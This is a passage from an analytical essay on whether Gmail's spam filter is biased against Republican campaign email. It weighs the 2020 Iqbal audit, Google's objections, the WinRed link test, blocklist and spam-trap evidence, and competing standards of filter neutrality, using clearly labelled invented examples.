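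Google's (2022) main technical objection was that the study had not examined IP addresses, domains or authentication, and so could not show how the filter works "in the vast majority of cases". Google also listed settings that senders control, such as the records that link a server's numerical address to a domain name. This is a sound criticism of the method, but an omitted factor explains the gap only if it affects the filter and also differs between the parties. In describing its filter in the same reply, Google gave no figures on whether Republican campaigns had weaker authentication or drew more complaints.

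We can calculate how large the difference would have to be. Suppose a party-blind filter looks only at whether a sender has a poor reputation. Let b be the share of mail from poor senders that goes to spam, g the share from good senders, and R and D the shares of Republican and Democratic mail that come from poor senders. The gap in spam rates is then

gap = (R − D) × (b − g)

For sender quality to explain the 2020 gap, the share of Republican emails that came from poor senders would have had to exceed the Democratic share by at least 59 percentage points. A difference of 59 points would have been enough only if Gmail sent all of poor senders' mail to spam and none of good senders' mail. If it sent 80 percent of poor senders' mail and 5 percent of good senders' mail to spam, about 83 percent of Republican emails and 4 percent of Democratic ones would have had to come from poor senders.

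That difference is large but possible. The shares are of emails, not senders, so a few heavy senders could account for much of it, and the later sample shows that the two parties can use almost entirely different firms to send their mail. But a slightly worse record among Republican campaigns would not explain the gap. Google would need to show a very large difference in reputation, or several smaller ones that add up.

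The matching also left out complaints by other users, which probably matter most for new test accounts. In the 2020 post arguing that political senders are not special, also published by CircleID (2020), the email specialist explains that a mail service cannot tell whether a new recipient asked for a sender's first few bulk emails, so it sorts them by how earlier recipients treated that sender's mail. If it let every sender's first emails through, spammers would exploit that.

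Axios reported that the researchers tried to control for earlier spam reports by having some accounts open messages or move them between folders. But those actions changed only the test accounts' own histories and had no effect on what thousands of other people had reported before those accounts existed.

### Is reputation a separate cause or the channel of unfair treatment?

If Google gave researchers every sender's reputation score, they could match senders with similar scores, but whether they should do so depends on what produced the scores. Statisticians often settle such questions by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

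Google's defenders could argue that the gap comes from campaigns' working habits. Campaigns in the same party hire the same consultants and share address lists, which affects the quality of each campaign's list. A poor list leads to more complaints and spam-trap hits, which damage the sender's reputation and send more of its emails to the spam folder. On this account, the sender's politics is correlated with these habits but doesn't cause any of these steps. List quality is then a confounder, a separate cause that differs between the parties, and researchers should hold it equal before they attribute the gap to politics.

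Gmail's critics could draw a diagram with arrows from the sender's politics to other people's reactions, then to the sender's reputation, and then to the spam folder. Politics could affect reactions because some recipients report mail from a party they dislike, or because a blocklist operator treats that party's domains more harshly. In this diagram, politics affects filtering through reputation, so if researchers compare only senders with equal reputations, the gap will vanish even though politics caused all of it.

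Both diagrams can be partly right. Suppose two parties each have 100 campaigns, all campaigns send the same amount of mail, and a filter sends all of a campaign's mail to spam if its complaint rate exceeds a limit. Thirty of Party A's campaigns and 10 of Party B's bought their address lists, which pushes all 40 over the limit. Hostile recipients push another 20 of Party A's campaigns over it, although those campaigns have clean lists.

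| Invented example: which campaigns we compare | Party A, spam rate | Party B, spam rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Campaigns with clean lists | 29% | 0% | 29 points |
| Campaigns with bought lists | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Campaigns under the complaint limit | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Matching campaigns on complaints hides the effect of recipients' hostility, so we find no gap and conclude that the filter has no political effect. We can still see the effect of hostility if we match on how campaigns got their mailing lists. Researchers should therefore match on what a campaign did rather than on its reputation score, which mixes the campaign's conduct with other people's reactions to it.

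Iqbal and colleagues seem to have had the second possibility in mind when they urged mail services to check that the sender properties they use do not inadvertently favour one side. But the reason they gave for leaving the server out of their matching was the size of the marketing firms. If they had argued that server reputation might carry political bias, Google's objection would have been weaker.

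Researchers can detect some list sharing by giving each campaign a different email address. If anyone else sends mail to that address, it shows that the campaign passed it on. The 2020 audit could not trace sharing this way because each test account used one address for all 236 campaigns. Virginia Tech's *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025) describes a project on the 2024 primaries in which some accounts donated and others did not. Accounts that had donated received more email afterwards, regardless of the candidate's party.

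There is anecdotal evidence of careless list use on both sides. Easton (2022), in *What's going on with all the political fundraising spam?*, describes how Democratic donors get emails from candidates they have never heard of, in some cases eight to ten a day, after their addresses end up on a site for swapping lists. *They Not Like US*, a Republican newsletter, says that the party does suffer unfair inbox placement but that "we ALSO abuse our lists". This admission carries some weight because the newsletter blames its own side while also accusing the mail services. Neither account shows which party's lists are worse on average.

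### Swapping the donation link

Targeted Victory's 2025 test avoided many of these difficulties by using the same email with different links. Gmail put the email in the spam folder when it had a WinRed link but delivered it when it had an ActBlue link. According to Townhall, the firm said its own network could not be the cause because other vendors' campaigns and personal Gmail accounts had the same problem.

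The 2020 matching could not have answered this question because a donation link identifies the sender's party almost perfectly. A Republican email with a WinRed link has practically no Democratic counterpart. Targeted Victory created the missing counterpart by writing both emails itself. If the two versions differed only in the link, then the link must explain why one reached the inbox and the other did not, since the text, the server, the sender's history and the quality of its list were the same.

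The test does not show why Gmail treated the link as suspicious. WinRed and ActBlue serve different parties, but their web domains also have different histories in other people's email. The result would have been the same whether the filter penalised Republican fundraising or any domain on a blocklist.

A larger test could have distinguished these two filters by adding two links, one to a Republican donation site that was on no blocklist and one to a Democratic site that was on one. If Gmail delivered the new Republican link and rejected the new Democratic one, the listing would be the likely cause. If it rejected both Republican links and delivered both Democratic ones, the charge of political treatment would be much stronger. Each version would also need to be sent more than once, and Townhall does not say how many emails the firm sent.

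Gmail kept its warning on the WinRed email even after Targeted Victory had shown that the links were secure, and Google's support staff gave no evidence for the warning. But security was probably not the issue, since a safe website can still appear in a lot of unsolicited mail.

A Google spokesman denied any political bias in a statement to Axios, quoted in Townhall (2026), and said that the filters use signals such as users' spam reports and "apply equally to all senders". Spam reports about the sender cannot explain the test result, since both emails had the same sender. Spam reports about other messages containing WinRed links could explain it, as could a blocklist.

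The most likely explanation is that the blocklist SURBL, whose data Gmail used at the time, had listed WinRed domains. The trade site emailexpert reports that SURBL removed WinRed on 20 August 2025. It takes this timing as a sign that SURBL was following its data, since the removal came before political pressure peaked. But the New York Post had published Targeted Victory's accusation a week earlier, on 13 August. The timing is therefore consistent with either a routine removal or an attempt by SURBL to avoid a fight.

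If Targeted Victory had repeated its test on 21 August with the same two links, and the WinRed email had now reached the inbox, that would have tied the problem closely to SURBL's listing. However, Gmail might have taken some days to reflect a change in the listing.

### What spam traps can show

A blocklisted link could send an email to spam, but that doesn't establish whether WinRed deserved its listing. The main evidence on that comes from spam traps. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that WinRed's emails hit Koli-Lõks's traps far more often than ActBlue's did. SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, said his company's traps showed the same pattern.

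Unlike complaints, trap hits can't reflect a recipient's dislike of a party, because nobody reads the mail that arrives at a trap. That makes them a fairly direct measure of list quality. Dijkxhoorn said that many of SURBL's trap domains appear in public only in registration records. He concluded that someone had harvested the addresses or, more probably, bought them.

The figure people quote from this evidence is ambiguous. Krebs on Security, describing a graph that compared WinRed with ActBlue, wrote of a "nearly fourfold increase in spamtrap hits from WinRed emails" in the last week of July 2025. This could mean that WinRed had nearly four times as many hits as ActBlue, or that WinRed's own hits had nearly quadrupled. Buzzetti's opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, restated it as four times ActBlue's "rate".

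The report gives the number of trap hits but not the number of emails sent, so we can't calculate a hit rate. If campaigns sent 40 million emails with WinRed links and 10 million with ActBlue links, and 1 in 10,000 of each hit a trap, WinRed would have 4,000 hits and ActBlue 1,000, even though the lists were equally clean. Dijkxhoorn said WinRed had been much more aggressive in sending mail, but that could mean sending more mail, using worse lists, or both.

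Traps are also a sample, and not a random one. Many of the old domains that Koli-Lõks uses probably once had American owners. If the people who had addresses there mostly supported Republicans, old Republican lists would contain more of those addresses even if both parties neglected their lists equally. Anyone who uses trap data to compare the parties should therefore ask which domains the traps are on, just as critics of the 2020 audit asked about its accounts.

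Campaigns share WinRed's links, so a candidate's emails can go to spam because other candidates email purchased lists, even if that candidate writes only to willing subscribers. In that case, the quality of the candidate's own list did not cause the filtering.

Email Chaos Theory denies that carelessness is the problem. It says that Republican campaigns' IP addresses pass the checks of Spamhaus, another blocklist operator, and that their emails are properly authenticated. This may be true without contradicting the trap evidence, because a campaign can send authenticated mail from a clean server while its emails link to a listed domain.

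WinRed responded to the blocklist operators by attacking their motives and nationality. Dijkxhoorn said that when he offered likely causes for the listing, WinRed replied only, "You are interfering with U.S. elections". It did not respond to Krebs on Security. WinRed says on its website that Spamhaus and SURBL labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". It also calls Google's use of a foreign service to limit American speech "foreign interference".

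The alleged label is the most important part of that reply, and where an operator is based is irrelevant. If a blocklist operator had listed a domain because its emails supported Trump, politics would have directly affected the reputation score, as in the critics' diagram. Dijkxhoorn maintains that SURBL ignores content and lists senders because their mail reaches traps. WinRed does not say which of the two services used the phrase, when, or about which domain, so for now its claim is weak evidence. The listing record and the trap messages behind it could show who is right.

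### What the lost donations can show

Ellis and Powell estimate that filtering cost WinRed's campaigns 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well they predicted what people would have given without the filtering.

The expected level is hard to set because donors' behavior changes with the calendar. *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026), a statistical paper on how customers and donors time their payments, identifies donors who give in bursts. Their share of WinRed donors jumped to around 60 percent in the week that included both the end of a fundraising quarter on 30 June and the Fourth of July. All the WinRed donors in the paper had made a first gift of more than $200, so the pattern may differ for people who give less.

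Ellis and Powell's second period begins on 30 June. If giving usually drops after the holiday, estimating expected donations from an ordinary month would exaggerate the loss. Suppose WinRed receives 1,000 first-time donations in an average week but usually only 600 in mid-July. A week with 250 would be 75 percent below the average but only 58 percent below the usual level for mid-July. The season alone probably doesn't explain the estimated 75 percent fall, but it could considerably change the dollar figure.

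The estimated 83 percent fall in first-time donations for February to April, when Outlook was filtering WinRed mail heavily, is much more plausible if it covers only Outlook users. If it covers users of every mail service, Outlook's filter could have caused the whole fall only if Outlook users normally made at least 83 percent of first-time donations, which is hard to believe. In that case something else must have reduced giving too, and a drop in interest after the 2024 election is an obvious candidate.

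In his headline, Buzzetti blames Gmail for all the missing donations, although the estimate includes the months when the trouble was at Outlook. His main argument is that a few companies have too much unaccountable power over political communication. That argument does not depend on the estimate, and he accepts that the filters may have been reacting to senders' behaviour.

This measures harm to Republicans. To compare the parties, researchers would also need to know how far ActBlue's first-time donations were above or below their expected level in the same weeks. They would have to estimate that level separately, because giving through the two platforms follows different calendars. In the statistical paper, bursts of giving through ActBlue clustered around Super Tuesday, when many states hold their primaries, and Giving Tuesday, a charity event after Thanksgiving. If WinRed's donations fell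 and ActBlue's did not, that would be good evidence of a gap, but it wouldn't show the cause. A blocklist that named only WinRed would produce the same pattern whether it acted on trap hits or on politics.

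## How far does a filter reflect the behaviour of its users?

Google's main answer to the charge of bias is that Gmail learns from its users. Kumaran describes the filter as "machine learning powered by user feedback", so if Republican mail lands in spam more often, recipients may have trained Gmail to put it there. Iqbal and colleagues tested part of this explanation in 2020, using the 36 accounts in which they interacted with the mail.

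### The experiment on user actions

The researchers divided the 12 accounts on each service into three groups of four. In one group they opened every email daily from 3 August, including those in the spam folder. In another they moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder, and in the last they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. They made these moves five times, every five days from 13 September. They moved all the mail because selecting by sender or topic might have taught the filter a preference.

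Reading the mail had little effect. Gmail's spam rates fell slightly for both parties, Outlook gradually let through a little more Republican mail, and Yahoo's spam rates rose slightly, though one would expect them to fall. Moving the mail had a large effect at Gmail.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic spam rate | Republican spam rate | Gap | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 points | 1 |
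| Inbox mail moved to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 points | 0.50 |
| Spam moved to inbox | 0% | 5.34% | 5.3 points | 0.09 |

The bias index in the last column is the researchers' own measure:

BI = |D₁ − R₁| / |D₀ − R₀|

D and R are the Democratic and Republican spam rates, with 1 for the accounts where the researchers acted and 0 for the untouched ones. An index below 1 means the gap shrank. Marking everything as spam gives 29.7 / 59.4, or 0.50, and moving everything out of spam gives 5.34 / 59.4, or 0.09. The index ignores direction, so a service that switched from favouring one party to favouring the other by the same amount would still score 1.

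Outlook and Yahoo barely responded when the researchers moved mail out of the spam folder. Outlook's spam rate fell by 5 points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans. This widened the gap between the parties and gives an index of about 1.2. Yahoo's gap also widened slightly. When the researchers marked everything as spam, Yahoo's gap almost disappeared, while Outlook, which was already marking most campaign mail as spam, changed little. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* notes that the study does not appear to give Yahoo's spam rate for each party, so we can't calculate Yahoo's index.

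Google objected that so few accounts could not support conclusions about users' preferences. That is a fair criticism of the small changes after reading, but a much weaker one of the rescue result, a fall of 62 points on a service whose untouched accounts hardly differed from one another. Timing is a bigger limitation, because the five rounds of moves would have ended in early October, before the final weeks of the campaign.

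### Did marking everything as spam make Gmail fairer?

Iqbal and colleagues write that moving all inbox mail to spam "significantly increased the fairness of Gmail", but their results hardly support this. After the moves, 45.8 percent of Democratic emails and 16.1 percent of Republican ones stayed out of spam, about half the shares in untouched accounts. A Democratic email was still 2.8 times as likely as a Republican one to stay out of spam.

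If a filter removes the same fraction of both parties' inbox mail, the gap in percentage points shrinks by that fraction. An index of 0.50 may therefore mean only that Gmail removed half of each party's inbox mail. A service that delivered no campaign mail would score 0, the fairest possible score on this measure.

The paper reports that spam rates rose 45 points for Democrats and 11 for Republicans, but subtracting the published averages gives 46 and 16.3. The researchers probably compared the accounts with untouched ones in the same weeks, when Gmail was rejecting more Republican mail than it did on average over the five months. If so, Gmail removed about 50 percent of the Democratic inbox mail and 41 percent of the Republican. In that case the response was not quite equal, but most of the fall in the index still comes from arithmetic.

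The rescue result does not have this problem. After the rescues, 100 percent of Democratic and 94.7 percent of Republican emails reached the inbox, so the parties were nearly level by that measure too. This is good evidence that the filter has no fixed rule sending Republican mail to spam regardless of what the recipient wants.

Gmail followed accounts' choices less closely when they rejected mail. Google says later mail from a rejected sender generally goes to spam too, yet nearly half the Democratic mail still reached the inboxes of accounts that had rejected all of it. Some campaigns may have written from several addresses, or the average may include mail from before Gmail adjusted.

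### Why both sides cite the experiment

Axios' *FEC OKs Google plan to keep campaign emails out of spam folders* (2022) reports that Commissioner James Trainor referred to the study at an FEC meeting in August 2022, and that Google's lawyer, Claire Rajan, said its authors believed their conclusions had been misstated. Rajan was relying on comments that Muhammad Shahzad, a lead author, had made to the Washington Post that May.

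Shahzad said that the bias was the filters' "default behavior" with new accounts and that it shifted dramatically once the researchers simulated users' preferences, according to part of the Post's report reproduced in the Pixel Envy blog post *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias*. MediaPost, a trade publication, quotes Shahzad as saying that the study shows bias "under certain circumstances" but nothing about a deliberate attempt to turn elections. Google's reply to the FEC also quotes Shahzad's complaint about people who "cherry-pick a few" of the observations.

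Of the three services, only Gmail showed the dramatic shift. The paper is also less reassuring than Shahzad's comments. The researchers found no action they could recommend to users that would reduce the bias on every service. They thought most undecided voters would never open the spam folder to correct the filter, and they wanted filters to be unbiased "at the outset". Google left this out when it quoted Shahzad on cherry-picking.

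The RNC, NRSC and NRCC make much the same point in their complaint, calling the repeated rescues "unrealistic". The effect of rescues depends on how many people make them. If 5 percent of Gmail users rescued everything and the rest behaved like the untouched accounts, the average Republican spam rate would fall only from 67.6 to 64.5 percent. About 55 percent of users would have to rescue everything to halve the gap between the parties.

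Still, an untouched account is a poor stand-in for a real voter, who may reply to a campaign, add it to a contact list or unsubscribe. A partisan might also rescue one party's mail from spam and report the other's, but none of the accounts did this. Researchers could rescue mail from half of the Republican campaigns and see whether mail from the other half also moved to the inbox. If it did, Gmail would be learning something broader than a preference for particular senders. A matching account for Democratic campaigns would show whether Gmail generalised equally for both parties.

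### A recipient's own actions and everyone's complaints

The experiment tested only personal feedback, where a filter learns from one recipient's actions how to filter that person's mail. A filter can also use pooled feedback, combining complaints from all its users and applying the result to everyone, including people who have never complained.

Personal feedback cannot explain the original gap, because nobody had given any in the untouched accounts. The Republican committees were right that Google's claim that users teach Gmail their preferences did not explain why Gmail rejected 67.6 percent of Republican mail in a new account. But they went too far in claiming that the study had "tested this very explanation", because complaints pooled from other users could have shaped the filter before the researchers opened those accounts.

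Since Iqbal and colleagues could not measure other users' complaints, the experiment neither supports nor refutes Google's claim that those users caused the gap.

Users' spam reports about one sender can also affect how a filter treats another. Google told Ars Technica, in *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"*, that its signals include whether an ad agency sends a lot of mail for its clients that users often mark as spam. A campaign with willing subscribers could then have its mail filtered because of its agency's other clients. Since the two parties tend to hire different agencies, a few careless mailers could affect many campaigns on one side and almost none on the other.

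Google proposed a different approach for political mail in 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* reports that the pilot program would "rely on direct feedback from each user". Google could have estimated how much of the gap came from Gmail's usual signals by comparing how Gmail treated the same campaigns' mail to new recipients before and after the campaigns joined. This would not have separated pooled complaints from the other signals that the program set aside, but it would have put an upper limit on the effect of the complaints.

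### How a small difference in complaints can grow

Google's 0.3 percent limit on complaints can illustrate how pooled feedback might widen a gap. In the invented example below, two campaigns each reach 100,000 inboxes, and slightly more recipients report Campaign B's email as spam. The filter then sends 5 percent of a campaign's next mailing to spam if its complaint rate was under 0.3 percent, and 60 percent if it was over. People open 20 percent of the mail in their inboxes and 1 percent of the mail in their spam folders.

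| Invented example | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the first mailing | 250 | 350 |
| Complaint rate | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| Second mailing, emails in the inbox | 95,000 | 40,000 |
| Second mailing, emails in spam | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Second mailing, emails opened | 19,050 | 8,600 |

The two campaigns differ by only 1 recipient in 1,000, but Campaign B's second mailing gets fewer than half as many opens. If the filter also treats opens as a sign that people want the mail, Campaign B will look even worse, and its emails could stay in spam mainly because they are already there.

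Gmail is probably less abrupt than this. Google says complaints have a graduated effect on delivery. The published requirement also dates from 2024, so it can't explain what happened in 2020. But any filter that sorts mail into two folders needs a cut-off, and if many campaigns score close to it, a small change in their scores can move a large amount of mail.

Chance matters more for small campaigns. Suppose a campaign sends 5,000 emails a day and each recipient has a 0.25 percent chance of complaining, independently of the others. It would average 12.5 complaints a day, but on more than a quarter of days it would get at least 15, enough to reach the limit. Over the 14-day window in Google's 2026 verification scheme, its complaint rate would reach the limit less than 1 percent of the time. A daily limit therefore catches some small senders whose recipients are no more likely to complain than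 other senders' recipients.

A campaign's complaint rate can also depend on how it manages its mailing list, not only on whether people dislike its politics. Gudeman (2026), in *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know*, advises charities to consider archiving subscribers who have stopped opening their emails. A campaign that did this would probably get fewer complaints than an equally popular one that kept emailing everybody.

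Gmail's earlier decisions can also count against a sender. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a help page for bulk senders, explains that both messages users report as spam and messages Gmail flags automatically harm a sender's reputation. One mistaken decision could therefore make another more likely, even without new complaints from users.

The complaint rate that Google shows to senders covers only mail that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients. Google warns that the rate may look low, or suddenly drop to 0, because Gmail is already sending much of the sender's mail to spam. A Republican campaign could therefore have a very low complaint rate even though much of its mail goes to spam. That would not prove that Gmail was treating it unfairly, since the people most likely to complain might no longer be seeing its emails.

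Users can break this loop by moving messages out of spam, because Google counts those messages as if they had gone straight to the inbox. But this only works if people check their spam folders.

### Why did the services lean opposite ways?

Gmail leaned against Republicans in 2020, while Outlook and Yahoo leaned against Democrats. This could be because the services have different users, who complain about different parties. But people can only report mail they receive, and most people who sign up for a campaign's emails presumably support it. Hostile complaints would therefore matter much only if campaigns emailed many people who never signed up, for instance by buying lists. The filters' leanings would then depend on both users' politics and senders' practices.

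The age given to a test account made no difference to how its mail was filtered, but differences between services' users could still affect filtering. A service with many older users could pool a different set of complaints and apply them equally to subscribers of every age.

Senders' practices alone cannot explain why the services leaned in opposite directions. The researchers signed up for the same mailing lists on all three services, and a campaign with a badly kept list would normally have the same problem on each of them. Bad Republican practices alone should therefore have made all three lean the same way in 2020, though the experts who told Krebs on Security that WinRed's methods had become more like spam may be right about 2025.

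In the published version of the study, which the Republican committees attached to their complaint, none of the emails had failed SPF or DKIM, and only 0.23 percent had failed DMARC. Failed authentication therefore cannot account for a gap of 59 points. But the figures do not show that every campaign had set up all the checks, since an email with no DKIM signature cannot fail DKIM.

Different filtering rules could make email services lean in opposite political directions even if the services had the same users and gave each email the same score. Suppose Gmail rejected only emails with poor scores, while Outlook accepted only emails with good scores. The following invented scores would exactly reproduce the 2020 spam rates at both services.

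| Invented score | Republican mail | Democratic mail |
|---|---|---|
| Poor: both services reject it | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Middling: only Gmail accepts it | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Good: both services accept it | 24.6% | 4.2% |

A difference in strictness alone could explain the results only if Republican mail were mostly very good or very bad and Democratic mail fell in between. That is conceivable, since nearly all Democratic campaigns in the later sample used one provider, while Republican campaigns used many. Researchers could check using the emails Iqbal and colleagues published. If the two services differed only in strictness, almost every email that Outlook let through should also have reached the inbox at Gmail.

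Yahoo's results do not fit the idea that the filters ranked emails the same way and differed only in strictness. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 points higher for Democratic mail than for Republican mail, so its Democratic rate must have been above Gmail's 8.2 percent. If the two filters had ranked emails the same way, Yahoo would have had to be stricter than Gmail and send at least 67.6 percent of Republican mail to spam. But the paper puts the share of campaign mail that Yahoo sent to spam at no more than 55.2 percent. Yahoo must therefore have ranked the emails differently, either because its users complained about different senders or because its filter gave other signals more weight.

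Yahoo's spam rate tended to rise in weeks when Democrats sent more mail (a correlation of 0.34) and to fall in weeks when Republicans did (−0.33). Gmail's spam rate tended to rise in both cases. A simple penalty for sending too much mail could contribute to the pattern at Gmail, but not to both patterns at Yahoo.

There is some evidence for different rules in 2025 as well. According to Barrabi, the inbox-placement data that Ellis and Powell reviewed showed that WinRed mail had trouble only at Outlook from February to April. A change in Outlook's filter, or in a blocklist it used, is a more likely cause than campaigns suddenly sending worse mail or supporters tiring of it, because other services would probably have reacted to those too.

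The mail services could separate these explanations by comparing the same email across services.

| Explanation | What the services' data should show |
|---|---|
| Different users | Gmail users report a given Republican email more often than Yahoo users do, and the reverse for a Democratic one |
| Different rules | Users of both services report the email equally often, but the filters put it in different folders |
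| Different senders' practices | Campaigns use different lists, servers or sending volumes for each service, and the opposite leans shrink when these are alike |

A service could compare complaints about the two parties' campaign emails by delivering a small random sample of both to the inbox, after checking them for malware. Ordinary complaint rates would not be enough, because each filter already affects which emails people see. Google's explanation would be much stronger if recipients reported Republican emails far more often. If they reported both parties' emails equally often, their current preferences could not justify a large gap in filtering.

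The parties could publish some evidence without waiting for Google. Google's dashboard shows senders their own complaint rates for up to 120 days, long enough to cover the last months of a campaign. These rates would have the flaw that Google warns about, so each campaign would also need to report how much of its mail reached the inbox.

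## What would it mean for a spam filter to be neutral?

Even if mail services published all their complaint data, people could still disagree about whether Gmail is neutral, because they mean different things by the word. In its reply to the RNC's complaint, which the FEC quotes, Google described its criteria as "neutral to the political affiliation of a sender" and as reflecting what users prefer. These can conflict, because if users want less of one party's mail, a filter that follows their wishes will send more of that party's mail to spam.

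### Five standards of neutrality

By the simplest standard, a filter is neutral if it applies the same rules to every sender, whatever their party. Google relied on this standard when it answered Andrew Ferguson's August 2025 letter. In Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said Gmail treats all senders equally, "regardless of political ideology".

A company that follows this standard doesn't need to know which party a sender belongs to, so nobody has to decide how much of the inbox each side deserves. Senders can learn many of the rules in advance, and a campaign is treated no better than a charity or a shop. But a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt only one side. For example, a rule against links to blocklisted websites affects a party only if its donation platform is on the list.

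Others would call a filter neutral as long as nobody designed or adjusted it to favour a side. A company can control its own aims, but not how campaigns build their mailing lists or what millions of users report as spam. If it had to answer for every unplanned difference between the parties, the safest response would be to filter less, which would let through more fraud as well as more campaign mail. But a standard based on intent doesn't protect campaigns from unintended differences, however large. It also becomes harder to apply once a company knows about a gap and leaves it alone, because knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it.

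A third group judges a filter by its results and wants the same share of each party's mail to go to spam. Missing emails can affect an election regardless of why they went missing. Buzzetti's complaint about unaccountable power fits this view, since four mailbox providers (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL) decide whether a donation link reaches a possible supporter. Outsiders can also check spam rates by counting, whereas they mostly have to trust a company's account of its rules and motives. The weakness is that spam rates don't reflect whether anyone wanted the mail.

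Both sides also appeal to equal treatment of senders who behave alike. Ferguson objected to partisan treatment of "comparable messages or messengers", and Google told the FEC that the 2020 audit had not compared like with like, because the two parties' emails differed. Raymond Dijkxhoorn relied on the same standard when he defended the SURBL blocklist to Krebs on Security, saying that it reacts to spam-trap hits rather than content.

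Under this standard, a campaign's result depends on something it can change, such as whether it buys address lists, rather than on its party. People who accept the standard can still disagree about what counts as behaviour. If a high complaint rate counts, a campaign with a clean list and many hostile recipients is judged to behave like one that buys addresses.

The last standard, equal error rates, is based on what recipients want. A filter can send a wanted email to spam or deliver an unwanted one to the inbox, and it is neutral if each mistake is as common with one party's mail as with the other's. Filters exist to serve recipients, so a voter who wants to hear from a Republican should have the same chance of doing so as a voter who wants to hear from a Democrat. Ferguson came close to this standard when he wrote that consumers expect to hear from "their own chosen candidates or political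 party". The standard is hard to apply because somebody has to find out which emails recipients want, and most people never say.

### Why one filter cannot meet all five

Suppose two parties each send 1,000 emails, and recipients don't want 600 of Party A's and 300 of Party B's. A filter sends 90 percent of unwanted emails and 5 percent of wanted emails to spam, whichever party sent them. It sends 560 of Party A's emails to spam (540 unwanted and 20 wanted), or 56 percent, and 305 of Party B's (270 unwanted and 35 wanted), or 30.5 percent.

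This filter has equal error rates for the two parties but unequal spam rates. To raise Party B's spam rate to Party A's 56 percent, it would need to send 560 of Party B's emails to spam. Only 300 of Party B's emails are unwanted, so at least 260 wanted emails would go to spam, more than a third of the emails people wanted from that party. The filter could instead lower Party A's rate to 30.5 percent, but then at least 295 of Party A's unwanted emails would reach the inbox, up from 60.

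| Invented example | Spam rate, Party A | Spam rate, Party B | Wanted emails buried | Unwanted emails delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 56% | 30.5% | 55 | 90 |
| Party B raised to Party A's rate | 56% | 56% | at least 280 | at least 60 |
| Party A lowered to Party B's rate | 30.5% | 30.5% | at least 35 | at least 325 |

A little algebra shows that this conflict doesn't depend on the numbers. Let u be the share of a party's mail that recipients don't want, c the share of unwanted mail that the filter catches, and f the share of wanted mail that it buries. Then

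spam rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

If c and f are the same for both parties, the gap in spam rates is

gap = (u_A − u_B) × (c − f)

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.85, or 25.5 percentage points. It disappears only if both parties send the same share of unwanted mail or if c equals f. But a filter with c equal to f is useless, because it is as likely to mark a wanted email as spam as an unwanted one.

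Even a filter that could perfectly identify which emails each recipient wants would make mistakes if it had to give both parties the same spam rate. If it sends 300 emails from each party to spam, it sorts Party B's emails correctly but lets through 300 unwanted emails from Party A. If it sends 600 from each, it sorts Party A's emails correctly but sends 300 wanted emails from Party B to spam. Every common rate produces at least 300 mistakes, while the imperfect filter with equal error rates makes only 145.

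Requiring equal spam rates would also reward a party for sending more junk. Suppose Party A sends another 1,000 emails that nobody wants. The filter with equal error rates would deliver 100 of them, but a filter that had to keep Party A's spam rate at 30.5 percent would deliver 695 more of the party's emails than before.

Researchers in another field had already proved that fairness standards can conflict in this way. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a proof about risk scores, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related one soon afterwards. Both bore on a dispute over COMPAS, software that some US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The software's developer replied that a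 given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The proofs show that a score can't meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

The same thing can happen with spam scores. Suppose a filter gives each email in the example a high or a low score. A high score means a 90 percent chance that the recipient doesn't want the email, and a low score means a 15 percent chance, whichever party sent it. For those figures to hold, 600 of Party A's emails and 200 of Party B's must have high scores. If the filter sends every high-scoring email to spam, that includes 60 of Party A's 400 wanted emails (15 percent) and 20 of Party B's 700 (3 percent).

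This filter applies the same rule to everyone, nobody intended it to favour a side, and its scores are equally reliable for both parties. Yet people who want Party A's mail are about five times as likely to miss it as people who want Party B's. Something like this could happen at Gmail without anyone there doing anything wrong, because a filter that scores an email partly on the basis of similar emails will mark some wanted mail as spam when it resembles junk.

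Treating similar senders alike also conflicts with equal spam rates if more of one party's campaigns buy address lists. To equalise the rates, a filter would have to let through mail from some of that party's list-buyers or send mail from the other party's careful campaigns to spam. Either way, it would have to know each sender's party and act on it, which breaks the standard of applying the same rules to everyone as well.

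### Is mail that someone signed up for always wanted?

How the standard of equal error rates applies to the 2020 audit depends on which emails count as wanted. The test accounts had signed up with every campaign. If signing up makes an email wanted, all the mail was wanted, and Gmail's spam rates of 67.6 percent for Republicans and 8.2 percent for Democrats were also its error rates. On that definition, equal error rates and equal spam rates are the same standard, and Gmail did not meet it.

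Under Google's broader definition, which depends on what the user wants, the audit can't measure Gmail's error rates because a test account has no real user with preferences. If Gmail's filter were as accurate as the one in the example, equal error rates for the two parties would require the share of unwanted mail to be about 70 percentage points higher among Republican emails than among Democratic ones. Google has published nothing to show that such a large difference existed.

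Equal error rates seem to me the closest of the five to what a filter is for, but only a mail service could measure them properly. A large gap in spam rates is therefore a good reason to ask a service for its error rates, but not enough reason to order it to close the gap.

### The election commission looked at purpose

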